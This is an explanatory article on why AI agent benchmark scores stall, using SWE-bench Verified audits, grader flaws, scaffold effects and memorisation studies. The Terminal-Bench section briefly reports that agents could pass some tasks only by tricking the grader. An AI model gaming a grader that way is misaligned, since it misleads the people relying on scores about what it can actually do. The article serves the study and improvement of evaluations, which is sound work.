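# When AI agent scores plateau: broken benchmark tasks or real capability limits

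## What a stalled agent score can mean

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for AI agents, which are AI models that work over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. A program checks each attempt, and the score is the share of tasks the agent passed. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers and regulators use them to judge how fast AI is improving. Scores often climb quickly and then flatten somewhere between 70 and 90 percent. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the best models went from 40 percent to over 80 in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports from real software projects, and then improved more slowly.

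A plateau sometimes means that the agents have reached the limit of their ability, but the tasks, the grading or the way somebody ran the test can also flatten a score. The number on the leaderboard looks the same in each case.

### How an agent benchmark works

Suppose a benchmark contains this task: "Order two litres of whole milk from the online grocer for delivery on Saturday morning." The environment is a copy of the grocer's website with a test account. The model cannot click on anything itself, so it runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions, memory and time limits. Here the scaffold shows the model each page, carries out its clicks and stops it after, say, 50 steps. When the agent finishes, a grader hidden from it checks the shop's database for the order. If the order isn't there, the agent fails the task, even if it says it placed the order. The pass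 rate is the share of tasks the agent passes.

Much of the trouble comes from the grader. In a multiple-choice test, a program compares a letter with an answer key. An agent produces an order, a repaired program or an edited file, so somebody has to write a check that recognises every acceptable version. If the grocery grader looks for one brand's product code, an agent that buys another brand of whole milk fails despite following the instruction, which is a false fail. If the grader checks the milk but ignores the date, an agent that wrongly orders for Tuesday still passes, which is a false pass.

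A broken task has instructions, an environment or a grader so flawed that the result does not show whether the agent did the work. If the task asks for a Saturday delivery and the test website offers none, no agent can succeed. A grader that accepts only one brand when the instructions allow any also breaks the task, because a pass then depends on which carton the agent happens to pick. Contamination is a separate problem. It occurs when someone posts the task and its solution online and the post ends up in a model's training data. The model then produces the right order from memory.

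Anthropic describes an agent that found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned for, but the grader failed it. The opposite error also occurs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, and doing nothing counts as the right outcome. Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and that the grader should pass it if and only if it completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws on the first criterion and seven had flaws on the second.

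### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top scores are indistinguishable but still some way below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

When a benchmark with sound tasks saturates, the models have more or less mastered what it measures, whereas stagnation leaves room above the top score that later models may use. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides on the same study, cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that later resolved. This pattern was common even before agents. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, sorted 1,079 score curves from language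 and vision benchmarks by shape. In 378 of them, the score rose early and then stayed nearly level, and in 241 it was flat for a long time and then jumped.

It is hard to know which condition a benchmark is in because hardly anyone knows its ceiling. Ott and colleagues point out that a perfect score may be out of reach for any system if some of the answers in the test set are wrong. To compare 60 benchmarks with one measure, Akhtar and colleagues used the highest score any model had reached as a stand-in for the ceiling. That is reasonable for a survey, but it always puts the best model at the ceiling. A benchmark stuck at 80 percent because 20 percent of its tasks are impossible gets the same reading as one stuck there because no model is good enough yet. They acknowledge that good estimates of the ceiling and of the noise in the scores are rare, and that the two conditions are hard to tell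 apart without them.

### Four explanations

When an agent score stalls, the remaining tasks may be broken. The agents may be running in a poor scaffold or on too small a budget. The models may have reached a capability limit, meaning that this generation of models cannot complete some sound tasks even when they are well run and correctly graded. Or the models may still be improving in ways the test is too coarse to measure.

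There is good evidence that broken tasks are common enough to matter. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the 125 tasks in the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work, that no agent had passed honestly. On 14 of them, the task author's own solution failed. On 8, crashes and other infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures, and agents could pass another 4 only by tricking the grader. There was too little evidence to classify 21, and the remaining 78 looked like real unsolved problems. The results show the same score of 0 percent for two very different tasks. On one, 33 attempts failed after using a median of about 275,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). On the other, all 18 failed attempts crashed before the agent did any substantive work.

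Anthropic advises developers that when a strong model never passes a task over many tries, the task is usually broken. The Terminal-Bench record doesn't really support that, since most of the tasks (78 of 125) were not broken. But people had written these tasks to defeat current models, and most had far fewer tries than the hundred that Anthropic gives as its example. In a smaller audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software, and they also attributed most of the failures (122) to the agent. They judged 15.3 percent of the verdicts wrong, mostly because the grader had rejected acceptable work.

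The scaffold can matter about as much as the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, reports in *why benchmarking is hard* that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models across several scaffolds and found that, at a given cost and on a given benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. They also found that a scaffold which helped some models made others worse. There may therefore be no single scaffold that a leaderboard can standardise on, and a model can look stuck because its scaffold suits other models better. Limits on money and time also affect scores, since an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a long task gets zero, the same as an agent that couldn't start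 it. When AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, raised the limit on an agent's total tokens from 1 million to 10 million, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25 percent.

A capability limit is the most common explanation for a stalled score, and it takes the most work to establish. It requires evidence that the tasks are solvable, that the grader accepts a correct solution, and that the agents had a fair chance. Even the 78 surviving Terminal-Bench tasks meet only part of this standard. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues call them "certified-unsolved candidates", and for 53 of them the certification relies on a single successful run of the author's solution. That run proves that the grader accepts one correct solution, but not that it would accept a different one. A capability limit is also a claim about what the current generation of models can do, so it can become false within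 a year.

Agent scores are coarse because the same agent scores differently from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing nothing between runs. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. One of the stronger agents ranged from 61.8 to 65.0 percent. If a developer had run it once before an upgrade and once after, this variation could have hidden a real gain of three points or produced a false one. None of these agents came close to 80 percent, and the spread may well be narrower for agents that score that high. But gains in ability are also harder to see at that level. Gundlach and colleagues argue that going from 94 to 95 percent often takes a larger improvement in ability than gaining one point in the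 middle of the scale. They therefore convert scores to log-odds, which makes the step from 94 to 95 nearly five times as large as the step from 50 to 51.

These explanations can all hold at once. For example, an agent stuck at 78 on a 100-task benchmark might fail 9 tasks because they are broken, 5 because it runs out of time, and 8 because the model can't do them. If the score also varies by a couple of points from run to run, a new model that solves two of those 8 may show no gain. If raising the time limit then lifts the score to 83, that identifies one cause of the stall but doesn't explain the other 17 failures.

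### The score equation

A little algebra shows how much broken tasks can hide. Let b be the share of tasks that are broken, p the pass rate on the sound tasks and q the pass rate on the broken ones. The score S is then:

S = (1 − b)·p + b·q

Suppose 15 percent of a benchmark's tasks are broken and no agent ever passes one of them, so b = 0.15 and q = 0. An agent that passes 90 percent of the sound tasks scores 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5 percent. Its successor passes 98 percent of them and scores 0.85 × 0.98, or 83.3 percent. The failure rate on sound tasks has fallen fivefold, from 10 percent to 2 percent. Someone with only the leaderboard sees the overall failure rate fall from 23.5 percent to 16.7 percent, and might reasonably think the agent still has a lot to learn.

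The agent has almost nothing left to gain. The benchmark's implied ceiling is the score of an agent that passes every sound task (p = 1) and fails every task that rejects correct work, which here is 85 percent. If all the broken tasks reject correct work, the ceiling is 1 − b, where b is the share of tasks that are broken.

The trouble is that quite different combinations give the same score:

| Invented case | b | p | q | S |
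|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, 15 broken tasks in 100 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0 | 83.3% |
| Weaker agent, every task sound | 0 | 0.833 | none to pass | 83.3% |
| Agent that passes almost half of the broken tasks | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 83.3% |

An agent can pass a broken task, as in the bottom row, if the grader is lenient or the agent saw the expected answer in training. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, tested the official graders of several agent benchmarks by running deliberately flawed solutions through them. It found errors in both directions, but leniency was more common. On one coding benchmark, the graders for 36 of the 106 audited tasks gave full marks to the reference solution after part of it had been removed. When q is positive, a score can rise above 1 − b, and it can also rise without any improvement on the sound tasks. If q goes from 0 to 0.45 while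 p stays at 0.90, S climbs from 76.5 to 83.3 percent, the same increase as for the agent that really improved.

As agents get better, though, lenient grading matters less and strict grading matters more. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive an equation of the same form for AI models that grade answers, with right and wrong answers in place of sound and broken tasks. In their example, the grader rejects 10 percent of right answers and accepts 30 percent of wrong ones. The reported score is then too high when fewer than 75 percent of the answers are right, and too low when more are. A system that is right 95 percent of the time would score 87 percent, because it gives few wrong answers that the grader could accept and many right ones that it could reject. False fails therefore lower scores most near the top of the scale, where agent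 scores tend to stall.

Solving the equation for p gives the agent's pass rate on sound tasks: p = (S − b·q) / (1 − b). Neither b nor q is on the leaderboard, so someone has to audit the tasks to find them, and p is sensitive to the audit's results. Take a score of 80 percent with q = 0. If the auditors judge 10 percent of the tasks broken, the agent passes 89 percent of the sound ones and still has substantial room to improve. If they judge 18 percent broken, it passes almost 98 percent.

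## SWE-bench Verified: the stall near 80 percent and the audit of failed tasks

OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026, after the best scores on the benchmark had stalled near 80 percent. For this audit, OpenAI had engineers review the tasks that one of its models had trouble solving, and they judged 82 of them broken. If no agent can pass those 82, the highest possible score is 83.6 percent, which the best agents had nearly reached. The audit makes a strong case that many of the failed tasks were unfair, but it shows less clearly how much of the stall they caused. Later work points to a smaller share than OpenAI's figures suggest.

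### How the tasks are built and graded

On GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, people report bugs and request features by posting issues. Someone with a solution submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A pull request often includes new tests, which are short programs that check whether the change works.

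Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. In each one, the agent gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix, about 3,000 files on average, and has to write a patch, an edit to the code that resolves the issue. The original fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

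Two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent, then grade the patch. Tests in the first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so if they pass now, the patch should have resolved the issue. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent passes the task only if every test passes.

The tests already exist, so nobody has to write a grader by hand. But programmers wrote them to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others. They also sometimes settled details in a discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a warning with the exact wording they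 had agreed on. An agent that makes the setting work, which is a sensible reading of the complaint, fails the task.

### The 2024 screening

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, but it worried that tasks like this one made them look weaker than they were. Together with the benchmark's creators, it had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings, so a single developer could remove a task.

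That rule removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. At least one developer objected to the tests in 61.1 percent of all the tasks and to the issue text in 38.3 percent. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so. Most are small, and the developers expected only 45 to take a programmer more than an hour. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 33.2 percent on the new set, up from 16 percent on the original. The new set is somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

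### The slowdown

A year later, in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent, a rise of almost 42 points. Progress then slowed. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9 percent in late 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*, and that was still the top score in February 2026. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.1 points lower, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with two of the people behind the audit.

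GPT-5's score and the later record aren't quite comparable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that the company left out 23 tasks that did not run reliably on its machines. Anthropic's later models ran on all 500, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Depending on how many of the 23 GPT-5 would have passed, its score on the full set lies between 71.5 and 76.1 percent, so the six-month gain was between 5 and 9 points. Progress still slowed sharply, even allowing for scores bunching up near the top of the scale. In log-odds, the reported scores rose by 1.8 in the year to August 2025 and by 0.35 in the next six months, about 40 percent of the earlier pace.

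### The audit

OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. It ran o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025, 64 times on each task and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers, twice as many as in 2024, independently reviewed each of these tasks. Another team checked each problem the engineers found.

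The reviewers also seem to have had better information than the 2024 developers. Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, told Latent Space she believed the reviewers could see the models' attempted solutions. She said flaws are much easier to find by comparing a smart agent's best attempt with the tests than by reading the task in the abstract. A reviewer with a plausible but failed patch can see which test it failed and whether the issue mentioned that requirement.

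The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4 percent. In 49 tasks (35.5 percent), the tests were too narrow because they required a specific implementation detail, so they rejected many correct patches. In 26 (18.8 percent), the tests were too wide because they checked for features that the issue didn't mention. The other 7 (5.1 percent) had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI illustrates narrow tests with the task pylint-4551. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the labels that show what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a parameter `a` is labeled as text but defaults to `None`, and the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`. A programmer could do this in many ways, but the original fix added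 a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent puts the same logic somewhere else, or calls its function `read_type_hint`, the import fails and Python stops before running any of the tests in that file. The agent then fails the task even if its diagram is exactly what the user wanted.

The example of wide tests is sympy-18199, a task from the symbolic mathematics library Sympy. The library's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, although both 0ⁿ and a then leave a remainder of 0. A short extra check would fix that, but the original pull request resolved three issues and also made the function work when p is a composite number, such as 15. The agent is given only one of the issues, but the tests cover all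 three. OpenAI's models often fixed that issue correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

Pylint-4551 is more broken than sympy-18199. An agent could pass sympy-18199 on merit by extensively rewriting `nthroot_mod` to handle composite numbers too. To pass pylint-4551, an agent has to guess the right function name or have seen it in training.

### The implied ceiling

Eighty-two tasks are 16.4 percent of 500, so b = 0.164 in the score equation. If agents never pass a broken task (q = 0), the ceiling is 1 − 0.164, or 83.6 percent. On that assumption, Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9 percent was 2.7 points below the ceiling, and the model passed about 97 percent of the sound tasks (0.809 / 0.836).

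The broken tasks could therefore explain at most 16.4 of the 19.1 points that Opus 4.5 was missing, or 86 percent. They would explain that much only if Opus 4.5 failed all 82 of them. It failed about 95 tasks in a typical run (Anthropic averaged its results over five runs, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*). It must therefore have passed at least 42 of the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI had selected using o3, a weaker model that scored 69.1 percent. To reach the maximum, all of those passes would have to come from the 56 audited tasks without serious flaws.

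Opus 4.5 is unlikely to have failed all 82 broken tasks, because GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of details it remembered from training. If those 31 were among the 82 and Opus 4.5 passed just as many, the broken tasks would account for 51 of its 95 failures, a little over half. Its pass rate on the sound tasks would then be about 89 percent instead of 97, which leaves much more room for later models to improve.

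OpenAI also writes in its summary that the tests "reject functionally correct submissions", but in the body of the post that the flaws made the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible". An extremely difficult task lowers scores without setting a ceiling. The tests for the 7 tasks with miscellaneous problems may not reject correct work, and if those tasks are not counted as impossible, the ceiling would be 85 percent. When the host of Latent Space asked what the real ceiling was, Watkins answered that it was "really hard to say". According to the podcast, SWE-bench's creators put it at 87 to 95 percent.

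### Comparing failed tasks with passed ones

The audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with. If the same engineers would have faulted half of the tasks that agents pass easily, the 59.4 percent rate would be weak evidence about why agents fail. This is plausible, because in the 2024 screening of a random sample of tasks, at least one of three developers objected to the tests in 61.1 percent of them. With six reviewers, someone is even more likely to object, although the second team should have removed the weaker complaints. OpenAI could have checked this by mixing in a few dozen tasks that o3 always solves, without telling the engineers which were which.

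Two later studies also covered tasks that agents had passed. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read all 500 tasks, compared each issue with the pull request that resolved it, and found a mismatch in 68 tasks, or 13.6 percent. In twelve of these, as in sympy-18199, the pull request resolved several issues but the agent sees only one. The mismatch rate was 41.2 percent among the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, and 5.7 percent among the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

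In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read a task's issue and tests, without seeing any agent's results, and judge whether the tests would reject some reasonable and correct fix. They flagged a task only if both models thought so. They first tried the method on tasks whose quality was already known from human reviews and agents' results, and it flagged 89 percent of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4 percent of the sound ones. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23 percent. It flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of the 30 best public agents had solved and 5 percent of the tasks that at least 90 percent of those agents had solved.

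So unfair tests are more common among the tasks that agents fail, and task difficulty doesn't fully explain this. The AI reviewers flagged 58 percent of the tasks that developers expected to take more than an hour, compared with 13 percent of those expected to take less than 15 minutes. But at every level of difficulty, agents' solve rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks than on unflagged ones.

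### Regrading the failed patches

A task with unfair tests can also be hard, so an agent that fails it may have written a bad patch. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, but only where a test required something that the issue left open. The unfixed code still had to fail the loosened tests, while the original fix and the patches that had passed before had to pass them. Aggarwal and Hu then used the loosened tests to regrade 2,186 patches that the 30 agents had written for flagged tasks and that had failed only the tests of the fix itself. Of these patches, 61 percent passed.

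One of these tasks, pylint-4661, shows why this is convincing and where it can go wrong. A user asks pylint to stop keeping its data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The hidden test requires a different location, the cache directory. None of the 30 agents passed the original test, and all 30 passed the loosened one. But the loosened test accepts almost any path with "pylint" in it, so it would also pass a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, a location the user didn't request.

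To find out how often loosening lets incorrect patches pass, Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests that neither reviewer had flagged. On those tasks, 29 percent of the failed patches then passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a case related to the one in the issue. Some of the 61 percent are probably incomplete in the same way.

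Regrading gives a better estimate of the share of an agent's failures that strict tests cause than the 86 percent maximum implied by OpenAI's audit. One of the two leading agents in the study, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, passed 396 tasks, or 79.2 percent. Regrading would add 41 tasks and bring it to 87.4 percent. Strict tests would then account for 41 of its 104 failures, or 39 percent. That figure could be too high, because some of the 41 patches may be wrong. It could also be too low, because Aggarwal and Hu did not regrade the 87 tasks that only one of the two models flagged. But to reach 86 percent, another 48 of the 63 remaining failures would have to be false fails.

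The tests also accept some patches they should reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20 percent of the passing patches from the 30 leading agents. Correcting for both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches could therefore give a score below the published one.

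### How many tasks are broken

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for Epoch AI published eight months before OpenAI's audit, gave a much lower estimate of the share of flawed tasks. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard agents had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6 percent of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved raises the figure to 10 percent. Brand and Denain concluded that between 5 and 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. Flaws at that rate could explain roughly a quarter to a half of the 19.1 points between Opus 4.5's score and 100 percent.

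Both reviews started from tasks that agents had failed, but one faulted 14 of 40 (35 percent) and the other 59.4 percent. Chance in sampling doesn't account for the difference, since 14 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 50 percent. Leniency by Brand and Denain doesn't explain it either, since they aimed for an upper bound and even counted a task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. More likely, the review with six engineers per task found flaws that the smaller one missed. Epoch AI still cites the estimate of 5 to 10 percent, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

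| Review | What counted as a flaw | Share of the 500 tasks | Ceiling if agents always fail these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Unclear issue or overly strict tests | 5–10%, extrapolated from 40 tasks | 90–95% |
| Wang and colleagues | Issue and original fix don't match | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| OpenAI | Flaws that make the task extremely difficult or impossible | 16.4%, from 138 audited tasks | 83.6% |
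| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that would fail some reasonable, correct fix | 23.4% | 76.6% |

The reviews disagree on the number of tasks with overly specific tests, as well as on the total. Wang and colleagues found only one task whose tests require an exact wording or value that the issue doesn't give. Aggarwal and Hu put 78 tasks in a somewhat broader category, for tests that accept only one of several valid choices, such as a particular message, order or value.

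Agents can also pass many of these tasks, so scores can exceed the ceilings in the last column. The 30 agents that Aggarwal and Hu studied solved 31 percent of the flagged tasks on average, and 88 percent of the others. With b = 0.234, p = 0.88 and q = 0.31, the score equation gives 74.7 percent, close to their average score of 74.4. If they had failed every flagged task, they would have averaged about 67. When Wang and colleagues removed their 68 mismatched tasks, pass rates rose by only 2.8 points on average. An agent that scored 80 percent while failing all 68 would have gained more than 12. Later models have scored above 90 percent on the benchmark. A model that does so on all 500 tasks has to pass at least 32 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged broken.

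## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: scores above the implied ceiling

The implied ceiling of 83.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified assumes that agents never pass a broken task (q = 0 in the score equation). But a test that requires a specific function name still accepts a patch that uses that name. In April 2026, six weeks after OpenAI published its audit, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9 percent.

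An agent might pass an unfair test by remembering the required detail from training, guessing it, or working out what the project's maintainers would have done. The auditors may also have misjudged some of the tasks.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved the 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. OpenAI's example is django-14725, a task from the web framework Django. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before answering), GPT-5.2 recalled that Django has such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to add it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

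According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2's chain of thought includes information from Django's release notes. These are public, and a programmer who works with Django 4.1 might know the parameter too. The model therefore needed only information about Django's later development, not exposure to the benchmark or the original fix. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would still leave the release notes in.

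To find out how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, original fix and tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its questions, the questioned model's general instructions and the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could have given the answers away in its questions, so another judge checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI's researchers then read the examples they published.

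All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 part of the title of a Django issue about a database query that shouldn't happen when the username is missing. The model wrote out the fix, including a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word and named the file and method that the fix changed. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID and returned the issue text and the corrected code.

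OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered. The published examples are short fixes. The one Gemini recited replaces a single symbol in two patterns to stop Django from accepting usernames that end in a line break. A model that can recite this fix could probably have written it without having seen it. Memory raises a score only on tasks that the model would otherwise fail, such as those whose tests require an unstated name. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but `edit_only` is the only such case it describes in detail.

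*The SWE-Bench Illusion*, an earlier study from Microsoft, tested models for memorisation without coaxing them. The models had to name the file that needed changing from the text of the issue, without access to the code. They also had to reproduce the original function from the issue and the surrounding file. The study concluded that memorisation may explain part of the gains on SWE-bench Verified.

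### The rise to 93.9 percent

The 93.9 percent comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. It is an average over five runs on all 500 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year, had scored 80.8 percent. In June, Anthropic reported still higher scores for its next models, according to the trade magazine R&D World (2026).

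OpenAI's engineers judged 82 tasks broken, which leaves 418. An agent that passes more than 418 tasks must therefore have passed some of the 82:

| Model | Score on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks passed, on average | Fewest of the 82 broken tasks it can have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51 |
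| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59 |

These minimums assume that the model passed every sound task. If Mythos Preview failed ten sound tasks, it passed at least 61 of the broken ones.

Anthropic checked whether memorisation could explain the result. A Claude model compared each patch with the original fix and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent had memorised it. Distinctive comments counted as evidence, as did copied code that could reasonably have been written another way, but the model was told to ignore overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A simpler program looked for long comments that matched the original. Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and older Claude models, and marked a task as possibly memorised if either check flagged any attempt at it. It then recalculated the scores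 without the marked tasks, across the full range of probability cut-offs.

A cut-off of 0.7 removed between 8 and 15 percent of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, which left at least 9.6 points of its original 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and points to similar gains on internal benchmarks that were never in any training data.

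The check is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence of how it passed so many broken tasks. Anthropic acknowledges some signs of memorisation. On one task, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to "recall" the original and reproduced its exact helper functions. When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level. Anthropic writes that this is consistent with the new model having memorised some of the harder tasks.

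The check flags patches that resemble the original fix, so it could also miss the kind of memorization that matters most here. If an agent remembers the name `edit_only` from Django's release notes but writes the rest of the code in its own way, its patch might differ too much from the original to be flagged.

Anthropic did not list the flagged tasks in the system card, so it is also unclear how many of the 82 broken tasks the filter removed. Suppose it removed 40 tasks, all of them broken, and Mythos Preview passed 94 percent of the other 460. The model would then have passed at least 14 of the 42 remaining broken tasks with no sign of copying. If the filter removed 75 broken tasks instead, only 7 would remain, and a score of 94 percent would not require the model to pass any of them. A blogger who writes as ddxgz made a similar complaint about Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic announced that the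 model's lead held without the flagged tasks but gave neither the tasks nor the filtered score.

### Why the public leaderboard stayed below 80 percent

SWE-bench's public leaderboard did not show the rise. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's ten best agents scored between 76 and 80 percent in the same month as Anthropic's announcement.

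Most of the difference comes from the age of the models. The leaderboard lists agents that teams have submitted. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) downloaded the results at the end of July 2026 for *Coding Agents Have Converged*, and all the submissions dated from 2023 to 2025. Teams without access to Mythos Preview couldn't have submitted an agent built on it.

The scaffold explains little of the difference. One of the two leading agents runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and scores only 1.7 points below Anthropic's own result for that model. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, tests every model with the same minimal scaffold, which has a command line as its only tool. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0 percent in that test, the same score Anthropic reported.

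A task that all the top agents fail may still be solvable. Liu and colleagues found 51 tasks that none of the ten best agents on the old leaderboard had solved. Mythos Preview fails only about 30 tasks in an average run, so it must pass at least 20 of those 51, and Mythos 5 must pass at least 28.

Many of the 51 tasks were probably just hard. In the 2024 screening, developers expected 33 percent of them to take more than an hour, compared with 9 percent of the whole benchmark. Liu and colleagues argue that one wouldn't expect this pattern if the tasks were simply defective. But Aggarwal and Hu found that harder tasks are also more likely to have unfair tests, so many of the 51 may have been both hard and unfair.

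### How an agent passes a broken task

Luck can't explain most of the excess. Suppose an agent had a 50% chance of passing each of the 82 broken tasks, for example by guessing whether to raise an error or return an empty value. It would pass 41 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Mythos Preview needed to pass at least 51 to reach its score, more than two standard deviations above that average. The chance of guessing right is also below 50% when a test requires a particular function name. And because Anthropic averaged five runs, guesses that vary from run to run would mostly have cancelled out.

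Stronger models are probably better at working out what a maintainer would have written. In pylint-4551, the test imports `get_annotation` from the same file as `get_visibility`, and "annotation" is Python's word for a type hint. An agent that follows the naming pattern and puts its function in that file could guess the right name without having seen it. A wide test such as the one in sympy-18199 may require extra work but no guessing.

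This kind of inference can't easily account for everything either. Even if Mythos Preview passed all 33 broken tasks with wide tests or miscellaneous problems, it still had to match unstated details in at least 18 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests.

The auditors may have overcounted flawed tasks. Mythos 5 fails only 22 or 23 tasks in an average run, so at most 22 of the 500 can be impossible, and at least 60 of OpenAI's 82 are passable. Those tasks may still be unfair, and OpenAI didn't call all 82 impossible. If Brand and Denain were right that only 5 percent of the tasks are flawed, the score needs almost no explanation, because Mythos 5 would have to pass only 3 of those 25 tasks to reach it. But both later reviews put the share well above 5 percent, so OpenAI's estimate is probably more accurate.

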